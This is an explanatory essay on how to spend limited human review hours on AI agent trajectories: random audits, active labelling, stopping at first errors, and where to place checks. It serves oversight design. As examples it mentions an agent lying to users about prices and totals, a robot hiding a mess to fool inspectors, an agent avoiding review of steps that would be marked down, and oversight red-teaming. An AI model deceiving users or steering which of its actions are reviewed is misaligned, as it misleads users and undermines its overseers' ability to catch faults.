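If the reviewer judges only every tenth step, the number of judgements falls from 156 to 15. But they still have to read everything up to step 150 to know whether those 15 steps were sound, so the review takes 116 minutes and costs about three-quarters as much as judging every step.

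The position of the judged steps matters more than their number. Judging the first 15 steps takes 15 minutes, because little comes before them, while judging the last 15 takes 121 minutes. A developer who chooses the steps that are quickest to judge will therefore learn about the beginnings of tasks and almost nothing about the ends.

Reviewers can read less if they are given a summary of the trajectory. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on the summary and one minute on each of 15 steps, the review takes 25 minutes. However, if the summary of the Lisbon booking gives the hotel's price as €140 without "per night", the reviewer will repeat the agent's mistake.

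### A few close reviews or many verdicts

At 156 minutes per trajectory, annotators can closely review about 192 trajectories in 500 hours. If a verdict on a whole trajectory takes 10 minutes, they can give 3,000 verdicts in the same time.

The 10 minutes is an assumption, and careful verdicts can take much more time. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for computer-use agents, three people independently judged each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The work took roughly 800 human hours, including a second check of the hardest cases. If three people each spent 10 minutes on every trajectory, 500 hours would cover only 1,000 trajectories.

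Suppose a serious fault occurs in a share p of trajectories, and a reviewer who sees a faulty trajectory notices the fault with probability s. The chance of catching the fault at least once in n reviews is

1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

Take a fault that occurs in one trajectory in 1,000. If close reviewers notice 80% of such faults, 192 close reviews have a 14% chance of catching one. If people giving quick verdicts notice only 10%, 3,000 verdicts still have a 26% chance. The order depends on s:

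| Share of faults that a quick verdict catches | Chance that 3,000 verdicts catch one | Chance that 192 close reviews catch one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 14% |
| 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 0% | 0% | 14% |

A close review takes 15.6 times as long as a verdict, so it finds more faults per hour only if it is more than 15.6 times as likely to reveal one. If a close review has an 80% chance of revealing a fault and a verdict has a 10% chance, verdicts find more per hour. Close review would find more if a verdict took longer than about 20 minutes and the review time stayed the same.

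The value of s differs between faults in the same trajectory. Someone who compares the Lisbon bill with the €700 limit will usually notice when the trip costs too much, but will almost never notice the agent's lie about the staff rate.

Neither use of the 500 hours is likely to find a fault this rare. Having a 95% chance of catching it once would take about 5,000 hours of verdicts or 9,700 hours of close review. A single catch would only show that the fault exists, and training a reward model to recognise it would take more examples.

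### Random audits

The simplest way to choose trajectories is at random. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the arithmetic of random sampling to a different problem. They propose that auditors question AI developers' staff about randomly chosen pieces of work, to test whether people still understand what their AI systems have produced. If 25% of the pieces would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. By the same formula, a rate of one in 1,000 would require about 4,600.

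The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total number of trajectories. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes a method for checking whether a company runs the language model its customers pay for, gives an example in which the company cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of the cheating. Here p × s is again one in 1,000, so about 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching the company, even if it answers billions of requests a day.

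Random selection shows how often common faults occur, and a developer can also use it to set an upper limit on the rate of rare ones. If reviewers judge 3,000 randomly selected trajectories and never find a particular fault, the developer can be 95% confident that p × s is below about one in 1,000. But if reviewers notice only 10% of faults, the fault could still occur in nearly one trajectory in 100. The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently. If they all come from one customer's tasks, a sample with few of those tasks may miss them.

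When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to choose audits, but still choosing some at random so that auditors can follow trends.

### Learning from trajectories that nobody judged

A developer can also get more from each judgement by using the unjudged trajectories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward for only a small share of its steps or attempts but must do well on all of them. The simplest approach is to ignore the unjudged attempts, but this makes learning very slow. The aim is to use them to learn almost as fast as if a person had judged every attempt.

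"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection's result well, and later that checking for visible dirt is a useful guide that takes even less effort. A few detailed inspections would then be enough to show which of these simpler signals to trust.

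They expect this to discourage some kinds of deception. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's happy reaction no longer predicts the result of a detailed inspection, but only if the inspectors look under the rug. The robot then loses a signal it needs.

An agent can also use the unjudged attempts to learn how its environment works without seeing any reward, because they show what each action leads to. A reward model can estimate scores for these attempts, with less weight given to the less certain estimates.

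Amodei and colleagues proposed a first test on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, in which the agent would see its reward for only a random 10% of attempts. That would remove 90% of the judgements, but they had not measured this saving.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for language models when a developer has correct answers to only some of the training questions. Methods that use no correct answers often reinforce wrong reasoning until training collapses. An earlier method, TraPO, avoids this by using a random set of labelled questions. *Smart Picks in the Dark* argues that random selection wastes labels, and instead picks the questions on which the model is most uncertain, as estimated from a single attempt at each.

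### Paying for each reward

In Krueger, Evans and colleagues' *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent itself decides when to ask for a judgement. It sees the reward for an action only if it asks, and each request deducts a fixed amount from its score. Its goal is to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus these deductions.

It is worth having a person score a step only if the score could change what the agent does. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a score for that position can't improve anyone's play. Similarly, every version of the travel agent has to read the user's request, so scoring that step wastes a person's effort.

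Krueger and colleagues turn this into a rule for how many times to ask about an action:

N = k × E × VOI / price

E is the number of attempts remaining, and k sets how readily the agent asks for judgements. VOI, the value of information, is the expected improvement per attempt from knowing the action's true reward. Suppose 1,000 attempts remain, VOI is 0.02, and a judgement costs 2. With k at 1, the agent should ask about the action 10 times.

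An agent that considers only one question at a time stops asking too early. A single answer rarely changes which action looks best, so each question seems worthless on its own, even though ten answers together might change the agent's choice.

Having to pay to see rewards also slows learning in the worst case. When an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees every reward for free, its total loss from imperfect choices grows as the square root of the number of rounds. When it must pay to see a reward, the loss grows as the two-thirds power of that number. With 100 times as many rounds, the loss is 10 times as large in the first case and about 22 times as large in the second.

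Krueger and colleagues tested their methods only in tiny simulated environments, with mixed results. In one, the agent had to pass through many situations before reaching a choice, and the rule above did best because it didn't ask about those situations. In a simple chain of ten situations, the rule earned more reward but asked so many questions that it did worse overall. When the penalty for each question was high, never asking did remarkably well there. They warn against treating these tests as a rigorous evaluation.

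Unlike human review, the setting assumes an instant answer about the current action. Krueger and colleagues note that a person can't give one to an agent that acts much faster than people do. In their simplest problem, the best strategy is to request feedback for a while and then stop for good, which is a poor plan for an agent whose tools and tasks keep changing.

Letting the agent in training choose which of its steps are reviewed also creates a safety problem. In practice, training can use only the rewards that someone has observed or a model has estimated, so the agent might learn to avoid requesting review of steps that a reviewer would mark down. The developer or a separate model should therefore choose what to review.

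### Labelling where the reward model is unsure

Most methods of choosing what to label select cases that are difficult for the reward model. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a form of active learning in which an agent finishes an attempt and then asks people about only the actions it is most uncertain about.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, measured the saving for step labels in mathematics. Their process reward model, ActPRM, has up to 32 scoring heads that share most of one network but start from different random values. For each step, ActPRM computes the average of their predictions and how widely they spread. It requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, either of these holds:

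- the average prediction is less than 95% confident that the step is right or wrong  
- the standard deviation of the predictions is above 0.005

A step with an average of 0.80 qualifies because the heads' combined prediction is uncertain, while one with an average of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.02 qualifies because their individual predictions differ. Using both tests worked better than using either alone.

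With labels for half of a set of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM scored 67.3% on ProcessBench, the same as a model trained on the full set. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. When Duan and colleagues later used ActPRM on more than a million solutions, it still kept 60% of them for labelling.

A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, supplied all the labels for these solutions, although Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM as asking human annotators about uncertain cases. People often disagree on hard cases, where a model still gives fairly consistent answers.

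Whether the judge is a program or a person may matter a lot. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a program that always prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward. In a further test with crowdsourced human preferences, none of the active methods did better than random selection, and none of the models learned the preferences well. Christiano and colleagues also found that choosing clips by disagreement made results worse on some tasks.

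One likely reason is that a model can be unsure because it lacks data or because the options are nearly tied. If two hotels are equally good, people's choices between them are close to random, and asking more people teaches the model little. Disagreement between several models is a better sign of missing data than a prediction near 50%, but it doesn't separate the two causes perfectly.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used human experts throughout. Its verifier checks a mathematical solution several times, each time identifying the first wrong step, if any. If five of eight checks identify step 4, two identify step 6 and one finds no error, the consistency is five-eighths. Experts labelled the solutions with the lowest consistency. They also labelled a small share of those on which the verifier was consistent, because a model can be consistently wrong.

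They collected more than 40,000 expert annotations over several rounds. On their own test, the verifier's F1 score for telling whether a solution contains an error rose from 75.4 at an intermediate stage to 83.1 at the end. (F1 combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of the right cases it finds.) Each round also added data, so the rise can't be attributed to the selection alone.

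Wu and colleagues also cut the reading time by having a language model reduce each solution to the steps that led to the answer, without false starts or repeated calculations, before an expert saw it. That is reasonable for a proof, where a false start does no harm, but the steps removed from an agent's trajectory might include one where the agent cancelled another of the user's reservations.

### Choosing convincing failures

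Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for human labelling that their reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The model must have scored at least one step in each of these solutions incorrectly, unless the automatic answer check was wrong. A label on an obvious mistake would have improved the model much less.

To measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, Lightman and colleagues first trained a small model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected for the training set, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. A large reward model labelled the solutions in place of people, and selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Nobody has shown that the same gain applies to people labelling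 agents, but if it did, the 26,000 hours for 10,000 long trajectories would fall to 10,000 hours.

The gain seemed to shrink when 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem were selected, probably because the selection became less varied. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in was unstable for unknown reasons, and the resulting reward models were no better.

Selecting failures left PRM800K with far more wrong solutions than the policy normally produces. Lightman and colleagues thought training an outcome reward model on these solutions alone would be a problem, since such a model's training data needs to reflect how often ordinary attempts succeed.

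For agents, the method requires judging each result before choosing which steps to label. It also directs most labels to trajectories with bad results, so few go to good results reached dishonestly, such as the trip that stayed within budget because the agent lied.

### Stopping at the first error

PRM800K's labels stop at the first incorrect step, and ActPRM and *OPV* follow the same rule. Duan and colleagues explain that it is hard to say whether a step is correct when it depends on an earlier mistake.

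The rule can save a lot of time if the labeller can stop reading at the error. In LongRCA Bench, the decisive error comes 42% of the way through a trajectory on average. In a 156-step trajectory, the labeller would then stop after about 66 steps. At one minute per step, 500 hours would cover about 450 failed trajectories, compared with 192 if the labeller read every step.

But if the labeller has to read to the end to see whether the agent fixed its mistake, each trajectory takes 117 minutes to read and 16.5 minutes to judge. Most of the saving is then lost, because 500 hours covers only about 225 trajectories.

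Results from coding agents suggest a compromise: a labeller could read until trouble becomes visible and then look back for its cause. Zhao and colleagues found that in half of the failed attempts, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and showed visible signs of trouble by about step 16. However, Zhao and colleagues identified decisive errors only after the whole trajectory was known, and the decisive error was not always the first one.

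Labels that stop early also leave out false reports at the end of a task, such as step 8 of the Lisbon booking, where the agent tells the user the wrong total.

### Choosing among agents' trajectories

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes a test on agents. The test used signs that a trajectory is worth reading, such as a user who corrects the agent or gives up, a tool call that fails, an agent that repeats itself, or a resource that runs out. Simple programs can detect all of these signs without calling a language model.

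On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, people found 82% of the trajectories chosen using the signals informative, compared with 74% for a simpler filter and 54% for random selection. Chen and colleagues calculate that the signals yield 1.52 times as many informative trajectories per review as random selection. With 3,000 reviews, that would be about 2,460 informative trajectories instead of 1,620. The study measured whether reviewers found the trajectories informative, not whether a reward model learns more from them.

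When each step has a machine score, the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores to flag trajectories for human review. *TRACER* (2026), which estimates the risk of failure in conversations between agents and users, compared four ways of combining signs of uncertainty. Using the highest values worked best, because breakdowns came from a few decisive moments rather than steady, moderate uncertainty. Suppose one 156-step trajectory has a risk of 0.9 at one step and 0.05 at all the others, and another has a risk of 0.1 throughout. Averaging gives the 0.1 trajectory higher priority for review, although the other contains the step that most needs a person's attention.

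Any filter used to choose trajectories for human review affects which problems people see. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* points out that a classifier favours problems it can already detect, and that negative user feedback misses problems users don't report. Extreme values, such as an unusually slow attempt, may be unrelated to quality. The page recommends including some random trajectories in every batch.

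A developer can correct part of this bias by recording how likely each trajectory was to be chosen. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the software that connects models to their tools, selects 80 attempts for annotation from each combination of model and software, 60 that fell short of full marks and 20 that earned them. It records the selection probabilities, although a language model does the final classification.

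Suppose 900 of 1,000 trajectories passed and 100 failed, and reviewers read 20 passes and 60 failures. They find a harmful step in two of the passes and 57 of the failures, or 74% of the trajectories they read. But each reviewed pass represents 45 passes, while each reviewed failure represents only 1.67 failures. Weighting the reviews accordingly gives an estimate of (2 × 45 + 57 × 1.67) / 1,000, so about 18.5% of all trajectories contain a harmful step. One more harmful step among the 20 passes would raise the estimate by 4.5 points, so rarely selected groups still need enough reviews. Weighting also cannot correct for trajectories that had no chance of selection.

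### Where to place checks within a trajectory

A developer can also check a trajectory at a few points along the way. A step's effect on later results can fade, so each check gives the developer a chance to see what the recent steps did.

Emadi proved that when the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks make the hardest step as easy as possible to judge. With m checks in a task of T steps, the longest stretch without a check is then T / (m + 1), rounded up. In the eight-step Lisbon booking, a single check belongs after step 4, where the agent misread the price.

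The total human time is the number of trajectories multiplied by the time for one final verdict and m checks. The table applies Emadi's formulas to a 156-step task. It assumes a signal strength of 0.2 and a contraction rate of 0.90, as in the earlier examples, and 10 minutes for each verdict or check. The times are roughly the minimum needed to answer the single question of whether one kind of step is better than another.

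| Checks before the end | Longest stretch without a check | Trajectories needed to judge its first step | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 steps | 62 million | 10 million hours |
| 1 | 78 steps | 17,000 | 5,600 hours |
| 2 | 52 steps | 1,100 | 540 hours |
| 3 | 39 steps | 270 | 180 hours |
| 5 | 26 steps | 70 | 70 hours |
| 11 | 13 steps | 18 | 35 hours |
| 25 | 6 steps | 8 | 37 hours |

With three checks, answering the question fits well within the 500-hour budget. Beyond about a dozen, additional checks take more time than they save. At a contraction rate of 0.99, final verdicts on about 24 trajectories would be enough without any checks.

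When the signal fades unevenly, Emadi places each check as late as possible while the first step after the previous check can still be judged. Suppose the rate is 0.80 for the first 52 steps and 0.95 afterwards, and the developer has 1,000 trajectories. The checks go after steps 24, 48 and 142. Spacing three checks evenly would put the first check after step 39, and judging step 1 would then take about 24,000 trajectories.

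Spacing three checks evenly across a simulated 20-step process with a constant rate made the worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than placing them early, late or at random. The simulation met the theorem's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real agents.

Emadi also proved that the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to a task's length T, as T / log T, to keep the number of trajectories from growing exponentially. Going from 156 steps to 1,560 takes about seven times as many checks, so the number of human checks per step falls only slightly as tasks get longer.

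A check can also reduce how much reviewers have to read later. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for systems of several agents, has a limited number of calls to a language model that audits the agents' work, and it places them to minimise how much unchecked information later agents inherit. Once a piece of work passes, the next audit can start from there instead of from the beginning. Human reviewers could spend less time reading context in the same way, but they would then miss any error that had passed an earlier check.

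### Combining verdicts, machine scores and step labels

A combined scheme can use each kind of judgement for what it does best. Suppose a model judge scores all 1.56 million steps of 10,000 trajectories, and a developer divides the 500 hours like this:

| Human work | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on randomly chosen trajectories | 1,200 at 10 minutes | 200 hours |
| Labels on the steps that the model judge flags as most suspicious | 1,200 at 10 minutes | 200 hours |
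| Labels on random steps that the model judge did not flag | 600 at 10 minutes | 100 hours |

The 10 minutes per step include nine for reading a summary and the relevant tool outputs, and one for making the judgement. Without the summary and selected outputs, an annotator would need about an hour to read up to a randomly placed step, so 1,800 step labels would take about 1,800 hours. Reading the context also raises the time for 600 test labels from 10 hours to 100. Labelling several steps from each trajectory would save reading time, but each label would add less information when the steps are similar.

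The verdicts cover kinds of failure that the machine scores may not reflect, and they help direct the labelling. A failed trajectory whose steps all have high scores is a convincing failure of the kind Lightman and colleagues looked for. When a trajectory passes but contains a step with a very low score, the agent may have succeeded by bad means or the score may be a false alarm, and a person has to read the step to find out which.

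For the fault that occurs once in 1,000 trajectories, the result depends mostly on what share of the faulty steps is flagged. Ten of the 10,000 trajectories contain the fault. If half of the faulty steps are among the 1,200 flagged ones and people recognise 80% of those they see, the scheme has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% of the faulty steps are flagged, the chance is about 18%, which is lower than the 26% from spending all 500 hours on verdicts. The scheme does better than verdicts alone when more than about 2% of the faulty steps are flagged.

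The random labels provide an estimate of how many bad steps the model judge fails to flag. If 18 of the 600 unflagged steps are bad, then about 3% of all unflagged steps are bad, give or take 1.4 points, and the judge would have missed around 47,000 bad steps in the whole collection. These labels should stay out of the judge's training data, or they will no longer be a fair test. If the step labels are to serve as approvals in MONA, the labellers also must not see the verdict or what the agent did next.

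A random sample this small can't test the flags on rare faults, because the chance that it includes even one of the ten faulty steps is about 0.4%. A developer can instead plant known faults in copies of ordinary trajectories and count how many the judge flags. With 100 planted faults, the developer can estimate the share flagged to within about 10 percentage points, but only for the kinds of fault the developer thought to plant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research and tests whether its oversight would detect this.
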